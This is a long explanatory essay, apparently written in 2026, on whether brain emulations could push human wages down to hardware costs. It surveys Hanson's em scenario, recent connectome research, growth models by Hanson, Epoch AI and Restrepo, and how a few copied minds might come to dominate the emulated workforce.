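# Brain emulations and economic competition: how biological humans and uploaded minds could be outcompeted, and what might protect them

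## What brain emulations are and why they might outcompete people

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Some writers call it an upload, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has written about the idea since 1994, calls it an "em". Hanson argues that once emulations are cheap, they will do most of the world's work, and competition among them will push wages down to roughly the price of the computers they run on. Biological humans, he argues, will then have to live on what they own.

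### From a brain to a program

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how to emulate a brain. Neuroscientists first learn to model the brain's small units, which might be synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. For each kind of unit, they need a rule that gives its new state from its old state and incoming signals. Somebody then takes one real brain apart and records every unit, its state and its connections. A computer applies the rules to the recorded brain, with some sort of eyes, ears and hands attached, because a mind with no link to the world would probably go mad. Laboratory research finds the rules, perhaps once for everybody, but the states and connections are specific to the person scanned.

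Someone could follow this recipe without knowing how a person plans a holiday or learns French. Hanson compared it to porting software, where a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program, as long as he understands the language it uses. He believed that good enough unit models exist because ordinary physics is local and finite and because brains keep working through small disturbances, but he allowed that the models might be hard to find. If nobody understands how the whole brain works, nobody can redesign it, so an emulation remains a recognisable person with a person's motives, and what economists know about people still applies to it.

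*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate question, and Hanson's economic analysis does not depend on the answer, since employers pay for the work.

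### Copying, speed and saved states

The rest of the argument depends on three properties that emulations have because they are software. One is that anyone with the file and some spare hardware can copy an emulation. The new copy has all the memories and skills the old one had at that moment, and the two diverge from then on. Raising and training a human lawyer takes about 25 years, but a copy of an emulated lawyer can start work the same day. All the emulations descended from one original form a copy family, which could have millions of members.

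Whoever runs an emulation also chooses its speed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that the running cost (hardware, energy, cooling and upkeep) is roughly proportional to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. At that speed, an emulation experiences 1,000 years in one calendar year and costs about 1,000 times as much to run as one at human speed.

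A computer can also save an emulation's state and restore it later. If a fire destroys the hardware, the emulation loses only its experiences since the last save, and Hanson thinks saving every five subjective minutes would be affordable. He expects minds to grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries, and an employer could then restore a copy saved at its peak instead of training somebody new.

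Because emulations can be copied, they could bring back the poverty that Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, described in 1798. He argued that population grows whenever income per head is above subsistence, the level at which people can just replace themselves. On a fixed amount of land, more people means less income per head, so population grows until income falls back to subsistence. A better plough raises income for a while, but after some generations there are more people, each as poor as before. Rich countries escaped this in the nineteenth century because wealth grew faster than population. But as Hanson pointed out in 1994, the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories can make hardware. If it grows faster than total wealth, wealth per head falls even while the total rises.

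### Hanson's argument from 1994 to 2016

In his 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson supposed that designing human-level intelligence from scratch might prove so hard that computers would match the brain's raw power long before programmers knew what to do with it. Copying a brain would then be a short cut, and investors would pay for it because human labour would still be valuable. He argued that the upload population would explode, wages would fall, and most of the copies would be of the few people most willing to work for little. Total wealth would rise, however, so almost everybody could be better off if ordinary people owned a spread of assets or if governments taxed uploads and compensated the losers. He thought bans and delays would make matters worse, because hardware would keep getting cheaper and the eventual change would be more sudden. Hanson called the scenario "rather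 likely".

*The Age of Em* expanded the essay into a description of a whole society. Most emulations live in a few dense, hot cities and work nearly all the time, the economy doubles every few weeks, and the era may last only a year or two by the calendar. Biological humans live comfortably on the margins of this society. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, then applies standard results from physics, economics and other sciences to work out what would follow. He calls the result plausible and expects emulations "sometime in the next century or so".

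His confidence is limited. He chose some of the book's assumptions because they were the most likely and others, such as competitive markets with little regulation, because they were simple to work with. Multiplying the probabilities of all these assumptions gives a low probability for the whole scenario. The claim about wages needs far fewer assumptions: cheap copying, hardware that keeps getting cheaper, and no authority strong enough to limit the number of copies.

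### Three senses of "outcompeted"

Biological humans could lose the ability to earn a wage worth having. They could lose their share of the world's wealth and population. They could also lose political power and legal security, leaving others free to take what they own. Each of these can happen without the other two, though they are easy to confuse.

People whose wages disappear can still keep their wealth. In 1994 Hanson imagined people who own shares in the firms that lend money to uploads. He wrote that such a person "could stop working, yet get richer and richer," because investment income would more than replace the lost wages.

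Biological humans' share of wealth can shrink even if their wages don't fall. Suppose emulations begin with 1 percent of the world's wealth and double it every month, while everyone else's wealth stays the same. After a year, the emulations hold about 98 percent. Some biological humans might also keep their jobs. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so Hanson expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers'.

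People can lose political power while they are still rich and employed. If every copy of an emulation can vote, one emulation can be copied enough times to form a majority, which can then rewrite property law. A small minority without jobs may still keep its property for a long time if courts protect it. But losing jobs, wealth or political power makes the other losses more likely, since people whose work nobody needs can no longer defend their interests by striking.

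### Where the technology stands in 2026

The usual starting point is the *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, when the subject was almost entirely theoretical. In May 2023 Sandberg and Allison Duettmann brought thirty researchers together in Oxfordshire to review the field. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) shows how much they disagreed. Robert McIntyre, of the company Nectome, discussed uploading a human within five years, or by 2028, though nothing since the workshop suggests that this will happen. He thought that a scan of every synapse could take one year and cost less than $100 million. Renaud Jolivet objected that earlier speakers had ignored the glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Barry Bentley reported that in the worm *C. elegans*, only about 1 percent of neuron pairs with correlated activity have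 a synapse between them. If that holds up in other animals, a wiring diagram leaves out much of what drives behaviour.

Progress has been fastest in mapping. A connectome is a map of every neuron and synapse in a nervous system, and complete ones exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and reviewers have fully checked 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Checking used to account for most of the cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images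 and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Since then, according to the 2025 survey, AI tools have brought the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging.

The newest result is a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September in *A connectomics milestone* and describe as the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses, and seven electron microscopes took a year to make the images, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many.

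Within days people were posting videos of the fly's brain playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers guess these values or fit them. In a fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron has identical parameters and one constant scales all the connections. The model still reproduces some simple behaviours, which is encouraging for Hanson's view that crude unit models may be good enough. The game-playing fly is weaker evidence, because its maker had trained it on a single track and it hardly uses its eyes. The startup Eon Systems claims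 to have joined a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. This claim also calls for caution because, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's published code rests on Shiu's earlier model and the company had not released the new part, the link to the body.

Recording a working brain is harder than mapping a dead one. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while resolving every spike, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will do so in a mammal in the foreseeable future. So researchers would have to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply what they learned to a human scan.

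Learning is the gap that matters most for the economic argument. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, points out that most existing models keep the strength of every synapse fixed. An emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories, so few employers would want it. The memo's author expects scientists to work out how neurons signal from moment to moment, but is much less sure about the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Drugs, hormones and lost sleep all alter those rules through molecular processes that current models omit. The imaging methods sharp enough to show the changes also destroy the tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapse before and after it changes.

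Cost is a further obstacle. The memo estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of the synapses in memory. At 20,000 chips each, all the AI computing power it projects for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. This is one person's rough estimate, made with an AI model's help, but even if it is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the first emulations would not threaten anybody's wages. Hanson's argument applies only once hardware is far cheaper. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away", and fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

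### If AI comes first

AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, and Hanson's assumption that emulations would arrive first now looks doubtful. In 1994 he based this assumption on his impression from nine years in AI research, and he admitted that many colleagues disagreed. In *The Age of Em* he judged from the pace of research that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations appeared. By 2023 the organisers of the Oxford workshop were citing shorter AI timelines as a reason to hold the workshop. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts human-level AI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and human emulation only afterwards. It estimates that emulating a human would take about a year even with superintelligent help, because technicians would still have to fix, slice, stain and image real tissue, and would want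 to practise on mice first.

If AI comes first, the long period in which emulated people do the world's work may never happen. Jacob Cannell told the Foresight Institute workshop that emulation must cost no more than artificial general intelligence to be economically viable. Hanson conceded a similar point in 1994, writing that human-level AI at competitive hardware costs would end the upload era. Much of the social detail in his book would then no longer apply, because it follows from the workers being human.

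AI systems threaten biological humans' wages for the same reason uploads do: they are software, so their owners can copy them, speed them up and restore them from a saved state. Engineers can also redesign them. In the 1994 essay, Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and wrote that there would then be "hardly any point in working". As with uploads, he advised people to own a diversified set of assets before wages fall.

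Cheap AI would leave emulations in a worse position than the ones Hanson described. Cannell named two motives for making emulations, profit and the wish to go on living, and cheap AI removes only the profit motive. People might still have themselves scanned in order to survive. Like biological humans, they would then have living costs to meet every year and little chance of earning the money.

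## How cheap copying pushes wages down to the cost of hardware

### The contract lawyer

Hanson built his 1994 argument around an emulated contract lawyer who is offered money to cover the cost of copying her. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would have to build a new life without them. Hanson supposed that she would agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. That would depend on whether its wages, plus the interest on any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living.

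If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start life in debt. A lender pays for its hardware, the copy repays the loan out of its wages, and enough remains for it to be glad it exists. Write w for the wage, m for the lawyer's minimum income, r for the interest rate and E for the copy's starting wealth. She agrees when

w + rE ≥ m

and E can be negative. Hanson added that the loan might work more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk.

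She might also enjoy her copies' company or resent the competition. Either feeling changes her minimum, but as long as the wage is above it, she will make another copy. That copy faces the same choice and, being nearly the same person, will probably decide the same way. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wage, and the copying stops only when the wage has fallen to her minimum.

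Most emulated lawyers might refuse to live like this, but refusing wouldn't protect their wages, because clients could hire copies of one who agreed. An emulation willing to work for a tenth of the usual pay could be copied to fill every job, whereas a human could fill only one. Hanson concluded that even a few such emulations would bring the wage down to about the lowest that any one of them would accept. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their work even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of all lawyers would be copies of the same woman.

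Wages can't stay below the cost of running a copy, since a copy that earns less can't pay for its hardware. Wages are only a little safer in trades where no emulation is trained. If pay is high enough to cover the cost of learning the trade, a lender can fund one emulation's training and then fund copies of the trained worker.

### An illustration with a million lawyers

In a hypothetical market, biological lawyers earn $100,000 a year. An emulation of equal skill costs $5,000 a year to run, including the repayments on its hardware, and some emulated lawyers will work for that amount. The wage therefore falls to $5,000, a twentieth of what it was.

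How many lawyers then find work depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly clients respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in price leads clients to buy about 2 percent more legal work. If the elasticity ε stays constant, the number of lawyers at wage w is

1,000,000 × (100,000 / w)^ε

| Elasticity of demand | Wage | Number of lawyers | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
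| 2 | $5,000 | 400 million | $2 trillion |
| 1 | $5,000 | 20 million | $100 billion |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | about 4.5 million | about $22 billion |

Total pay started at $100 billion and can rise twentyfold or fall by more than three quarters, but the wage is $5,000 in every row. Economists often answer fears of automation by saying, correctly, that the number of jobs isn't fixed. The top row has 399 million new jobs, but a biological lawyer can't earn more than $5,000 in any of them.

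Speed doesn't change this result. An emulation running at speed 1,000 costs about $5 million a year but does the work of a thousand lawyers, so clients pay the same for each contract.

The illustration covers a single trade and assumes the rest of the economy stays the same. If emulations enter every trade at once, displaced lawyers have no better-paid work to move to, but the number of clients also grows. Predicting the overall effect therefore requires a model of the whole economy.

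### Four assumptions behind the result

The argument depends on emulations being close substitutes for the workers they replace. Two fresh copies of one lawyer are perfect substitutes for each other, so wages among emulations can fall even if no biological client trusts an emulation. Biological lawyers lose their wages only if clients will accept emulations instead. Hanson expected this to take time, partly because early emulations would lack bodies and partly because people learn most of a job by working beside colleagues, who at first would nearly all be biological and slower than the emulations. A million copies of one mind might also have few fresh ideas. But he thought sameness could be an advantage in contract law, because a client who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the rest.

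Wages fall to the cost of hardware only if anyone willing to copy is free to do so and lenders can collect their debts. A ban on copying, or a refusal by courts to enforce the loans, would stop the process wherever the law applied. High training costs would slow it. Hanson compared a trained emulation to software, which firms sell for more than the cost of one more copy to recover development costs. A family of copies might likewise charge more than the cost of running another copy until a rival family learned the trade or someone ran stolen copies.

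A third condition is that factories can keep producing hardware without a sharp rise in its price. Suppose they can't, and emulated lawyers can still charge $50,000 a year. They will bid against one another for machines until nearly everything they earn above subsistence goes to the machines' owners as rent. A biological lawyer doesn't need to rent a machine to think, so he keeps the whole $50,000. A hardware shortage would therefore protect biological wages for as long as it lasted.

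The hardware for an emulation might take decades to become cheap. The LessWrong memo's middle estimate was 20,000 AI chips for one emulation at human speed, and that cost would have to halve about fourteen times to reach the price of one chip. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles roughly every two years, so fourteen halvings would take almost 30 years. In *Discussion*, a reply to an economic model of AI and wages, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that such rates will last. Adjusted for quality, the price of ordinary microprocessors fell 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Specialised chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. At 8 percent a year, fourteen halvings would take more than a century.

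Finally, the emulations must not be able to organise a cartel. If one body controlled every emulated lawyer in the illustration and the elasticity were 2, its most profitable wage would be $10,000, twice the running cost. It would employ 100 million lawyers and collect a surplus of $500 billion a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients would cut back so little that the cartel would gain from every price increase. But any outsider who can learn law would then have a reason to borrow money and start copying. Members of one copy family might well agree to limit their numbers, and Hanson thought some families would centralise the decision. Agreement among all the families is much harder, and Hanson stated in a footnote that his result needs enough willing emulations to make a conspiracy fail.

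Hanson's assumptions about substitution and hardware will probably become more realistic as engineering advances. Policy could most easily make false the assumptions of free copying and no cartel, because both depend on what governments allow.

### Why Malthus might be right about copies

The economist Bryan Caplan rejects much of *The Age of Em* but accepts its reasoning about wages. On Econlib in 2016, he called the Malthusian model of biological humans "a colossal failure for centuries" but wrote that the model "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

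*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives a compact explanation of the difference. Before industry, output depended on technology, land and labour:

Y = A F(T, L)

Land (T) was the scarce input and labour (L) the reproducible one. In the industrial economy, capital (K) takes the place of land:

Y = A F(K, L)

Factories can produce machines much faster than families can raise workers, so labour became the scarce input, and wages rose along with a twentyfold increase in output. Cheap copying would make labour reproducible again.

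Copying would also reduce differences in pay. In a passage Caplan quotes, Hanson points out that the best worker in a trade can be as plentiful as the worst, so being clever or healthy no longer earns a premium. Pay would still have to cover the cost of training. Employers today hire fewer lawyers than they would like because lawyers cost more than janitors. Hanson expects them to hire more lawyers relative to janitors if the two cost about the same.

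### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put this reasoning into a standard growth model, first announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) as covering both uploads and AIs. In its simplest version, output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U

A is the level of technology and M is the stock of ordinary computers, the kind that help people work. K is all other capital, including education. Labour L is the sum of human labour H and machine labour U. The economy spends its output on consumption C or on more capital, and P is the price of computers:

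Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

A prime marks the amount added per year. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson made them add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

In this economy, ordinary computers complement people. An increase in M makes each hour of labour more productive, which raises wages, and computers have mostly worked this way so far. Machines that can do a person's whole job substitute for people, because U adds to the same total as H. While such machines cost more than they could earn, nobody buys them, so U is zero and the wage is αY/H, which rises with output per person.

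Once P is low enough, investors start buying machine workers, and they keep buying until a machine worker earns the same return as an ordinary computer. From then on the wage, for machines and humans alike, is

wage = (I − g_P) P

where I is the interest rate and g_P is the yearly rate of change of the computer price, a negative number. With a constant interest rate and a steady decline in computer prices, wages fall exactly as fast as computers get cheaper. If computers halve in price every two years, so do wages.

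The growth rate of output changes too. Writing g for each quantity's growth rate, Hanson derives

before: g_Y = (g_A + α g_H − γ g_P) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g_Y = (g_A − (α + γ) g_P) / (1 − β − α − γ)

He sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The human population grows 1.5 percent a year, technology improves 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows 4.3 percent a year before machine workers arrive and 45 percent a year afterwards, so the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Growth speeds up because the exponent that governs how falling computer prices affect output rises from 0.02 to 0.27, and because births no longer limit the workforce. Output per worker keeps shrinking because the machine workforce doubles about every ten months, faster than output does.

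Hanson calls these parameter values conservative, and the results are sensitive to them. When he raises the exponents by a fifth and adjusts technology to keep the earlier growth rate, the new doubling time drops below six months. In a version where technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. A model this sensitive can't predict a date or a rate, but it does show why a long history of machines raising wages is weak evidence about machines that can do the whole job.

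A further version lets computers take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The change may still be quick. In one example, computers go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds the same rise and fall. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, the fall begins at a lower level of automation. Under full automation, wages end up equal to the return on capital. That result applies directly to emulations, since a worker who can be manufactured is a capital good.

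### From eighteen months to one month

Hanson's best-known forecast is that an emulation economy would double every month or faster. He bases it on the history of growth and the speed of factories, not on the arguments above.

*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, divides the past into eras of steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 15. Growth sped up about 250 times at the first transition and 60 times at the second. He reasons that a similar jump from today's rate would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. His own factors give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Two past transitions are also very little to extrapolate from.

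The argument from factories is better supported. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy grows far more slowly because there would be no one to run the new machines. If factories also made the workers, output would grow in proportion to capital, and the whole economy could grow as fast as factories can double capital. *The Age of Em* gives the example of 3D printers, some of which can print half their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book.

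Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim" on Econlib. He objected that real growth runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources, location and any task that emulations turn out to be bad at. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a follow-up, he predicted that the economy will never double in a year, let alone a month. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments which piece of infrastructure could not double in a year, however far technology advanced. Caplan's case against doubling in a month is persuasive, but his claim that the economy will never double in a year is less so. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that robots building robots could double in number in about a year with present physical technology and plenty of AI to direct them. The last doubling took six years. Hanson has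 since written of doubling "every few months or faster", in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes.

Wages can fall without growth this fast. Caplan's bottlenecks could make them fall further. If zoning delays factories and roads while chip plants keep producing hardware for more emulations, each worker has less to work with. The bottlenecks protect wages only if they also slow the chip plants.

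### Technical progress

For two centuries technology and capital have made workers more productive faster than the number of workers has grown. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* examines whether this could continue once artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can do every job a human can. It starts from a simple production function, Y = A L^a K^b, in which the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

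wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b

More technology (A) or capital (K) raises the wage, and more labour (L) lowers it. Production also depends on land, energy and other things that investment can't multiply, so a + b is less than one.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and land accounts for the remaining 0.1. If AGI multiplies the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else grows, wages fall to about 6 percent of their old level. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, they fall only to 50 percent, which a doubling of productivity would offset. Wages in the early years therefore depend mainly on whether factories, railways and power stations can keep up with the number of artificial workers. Epoch AI's essay points out that doubling the American rail network would be a monumental task, while the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years. But AI could speed up both construction and invention, and the essay's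 author thinks this might well hold wages up for many years.

In the long run he expects scarcity to lower wages more than invention raises them, because invention has limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the number of artificial workers keeps growing while the supply of land and energy stays fixed. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people starve and labour becomes scarce again. Artificial workers don't eat, so the floor on wages becomes the cost of their energy. They could also bid up the price of land until biological workers couldn't afford food on their wages.

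The author guesses, without a calculation, that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. In making these estimates, the author allows for customers who prefer to hire humans and regulations that shield human workers. The estimates concern AGI, so they don't provide a timetable for emulations.

The reasoning behind them mostly carries over. Progress may be an even weaker defence against emulations that are free to copy themselves. Whenever an invention raises an emulation's earnings above its running cost, somebody gains by running another one, so the benefit goes into a larger population, as it did with Malthus's plough. Wages would stay up only if progress kept outpacing the building of hardware. The essay's prediction that AGI will need less energy than a human for the same work transfers less well, because it rests partly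 on humans getting tired and often being lazy. An emulation inherits both faults, though an employer can pick a hard-working original and restore a rested copy.

### Jobs that only humans can do

Some human workers could grow rich if the automated economy needed them and couldn't replace them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers who purely complement automated production, and their wage rises in step with total output. In Hanson's growth model, if exclusively human jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with it by about 30 percent a year.

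Emulations could probably do nearly all the work an automated economy needs, because an emulation has the same skills as the person it came from. The main exception is work that customers value because a biological human does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people watch for human struggle and achievement. Hanson expected some rich people to keep paying for human servants and entertainers. The number of people who could live this way depends on how much the customers own and how strongly they prefer biological humans, and customers who are emulations might prefer emulated athletes.

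Physical work is another possible refuge for human workers, at least from AI. Moravec's paradox is that seeing, moving and handling things, which people find easy, can take far more computing than logic or mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people could keep physical jobs for a long time if those jobs took enough computing power to automate. They could keep them indefinitely if computing power stopped growing, and labour would then keep a positive share of income. Physical work offers much less protection against emulations, because running a whole brain takes roughly the same hardware whether it is catching a ball or solving an equation. The only extra cost is the robot body.

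### Comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would. Even someone who is worse than others at everything has a comparative advantage in something, and total output is highest when people specialise and trade. Some commentators conclude that humans will always have work.

They may well be right about the work, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an emulation, including its robot body, costs $5,000 a year. It drafts ten times as many contracts as a biological human and cooks twice as many meals. The human should cook, since his disadvantage is smaller there. But a restaurant can buy twice his output for $5,000, so it will pay him no more than $2,500. Drafting contracts would earn him at most $500. Cooking is therefore his better option, but he can't live on the pay. Epoch AI also points out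 that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

Restrepo (2025) gives another reply in *We Won't be Missed*. In the textbook case of trade between two countries, at least one specialises completely. But when one country is enormous, it makes both goods, and its own costs set the price of each. Computers would be like the enormous country. If they produced only some of the things that growth depends on and left the rest to a fixed number of humans, the human part would limit growth, and it would be profitable to automate that part as well.

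### Could workers end up better off?

Restrepo's full model gives workers better prospects than Hanson's does. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing. Work that growth can't do without he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food. Other work is supplementary, and he suggests the arts and hospitality as possible examples. As computing power grows, computers take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. For people whose most demanding tasks computers also perform, the wage becomes

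wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

and people in the remaining human-only jobs earn less than that, because otherwise somebody would automate those jobs too. The formula fits emulations even better than AI. An AI system might need very different amounts of computing to replace a surgeon and a clerk, whereas one emulation takes roughly the same hardware as another. Biological wages would then cluster around the rental price of one emulation's hardware, whatever the occupation.

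Restrepo also proves that if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total human wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would make as much as they used to. A competitive economy already puts workers to their most productive use, so they must be worth at least that much where they are. If production also needs land or energy, the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for those inputs, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. He thinks the losses would be limited, because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and because people who lost wages could gain as landowners.

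Thompson and colleagues consider the gain to workers "much less assured", partly because no amount of labour can produce some inputs, such as rare earth minerals. They also note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers start from partial automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over a job's most expert tasks. Restrepo's model also treats the growth of computing power as given, whereas in Hanson's account investors decide how much hardware to build and keep building as long as it is profitable.

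The dispute with Hanson therefore depends on how much the other scarce inputs matter. In Hanson's model, inputs that investment can't expand have a combined exponent of 0.23, and wages halve every two years. In the illustration above, land's exponent was only 0.1. With that exponent, labour and capital would have to double 56 times for scarce land alone to cut wages to a fiftieth. That would take less than five years at one doubling a month and about 85 years at one every eighteen months. Hanson's conclusion that wages fall would still hold in a much slower economy, but biological workers might then have most of a lifetime to prepare.

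*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on labour income. The shrinking range of tasks that need a human pulls it down, while better tools and more capital per worker push it up. Labour income can survive even as automation approaches 100 percent of tasks, if tools and capital improve fast enough. Emulations would make that harder. Hanson pictures human tasks as high ground and machine tasks as a rising ocean. An emulation is about as good as a person at nearly everything, so a small further drop in its cost would flood a wide plateau of jobs almost at once, leaving little time for better tools and more capital to offset the lost income.

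Even where wages don't fall, they become a tiny part of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. In his model, every worker still earns a positive wage, but labour's share of income approaches zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

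## Which emulations survive the competition, and what their lives would be like

### Why uploading does not protect a worker

A biological lawyer whose wage is falling might have herself scanned. As an emulation she could live on $5,000 a year and accept pay she couldn't have survived on before. But she would then compete with every other emulated lawyer, and a small difference between two emulations can put one of them out of work.

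Suppose three emulated lawyers draft contracts. Each needs some minimum yearly income, which covers the $5,000 running cost and anything else she insists on. The lowest price she can accept for a contract is

price = minimum income / contracts per year

| Lawyer | Minimum income | Contracts per year | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $5,000 | 100 | $50.00 |
| Beth | $5,000 | 90 | $55.56 |
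| Carla | $6,000 | 130 | $46.15 |

Carla wins, although she asks for the most money. Once there are enough copies of her, a contract costs $46.15. At that price Ana earns about $4,615 a year and Beth about $4,154, so neither can pay for her own hardware. Hanson made the same point in a 1994 footnote, specifying that he meant wages per unit of product, not per hour.

Ana and Beth would be safe only if nobody could copy Carla. Much like a biological worker, an uploaded worker outside the winning families has to live on what she owns. Hanson advised people who don't want to be copied in large numbers to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage", but the lineage is rich only if it started with assets.

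### From billions of people to a thousand originals

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy families. These families would each go by a single name, such as "John", know one another well, and discriminate against rarer families. By the time companies have scanned 1,000 useful people and found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives his range as a few hundred to a thousand originals, with perhaps billions or trillions of copies of each. A thousand people would be about one in eight million of those now alive.

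Lending helps limit how many different people are copied. Lenders will prefer another copy of someone whose earlier copies repaid their loans over a newly scanned stranger. Early emulations also gain experience before the others arrive. In 1994 Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, or if hardware was already cheap enough to run the first uploads very fast. This was one of his reasons for opposing delay, since hardware would get cheaper in the meantime and give the first uploads a longer head start.

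The figure of a thousand is a guess, and Hanson's book also considers a much larger number of viable families. Even with a million originals, only one person in eight thousand would be among them.

Hanson expects the winners to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He predicts they will tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, calm, religious, married and early risers, because he thinks such people are more productive. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would also have to be unusually willing to take risks.

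On Econlib, Bryan Caplan objected that Hanson predicts emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary humans while also saying that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. He asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people. This is a good objection to the book's predictions about religion and romance, but it doesn't weaken the argument about wages, since robot-like workers would presumably accept low pay at least as readily as ordinary people would.

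### Working for little without being as poor as possible

Selection for people who accept low pay would be far faster among emulations than among biological humans. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate, a group grows about 4.5-fold each generation and takes around 250 years to grow a millionfold, while an emulation whose copies double every month takes 20 months. Copies also start with all of their parent's values, whereas children pick up many of theirs elsewhere.

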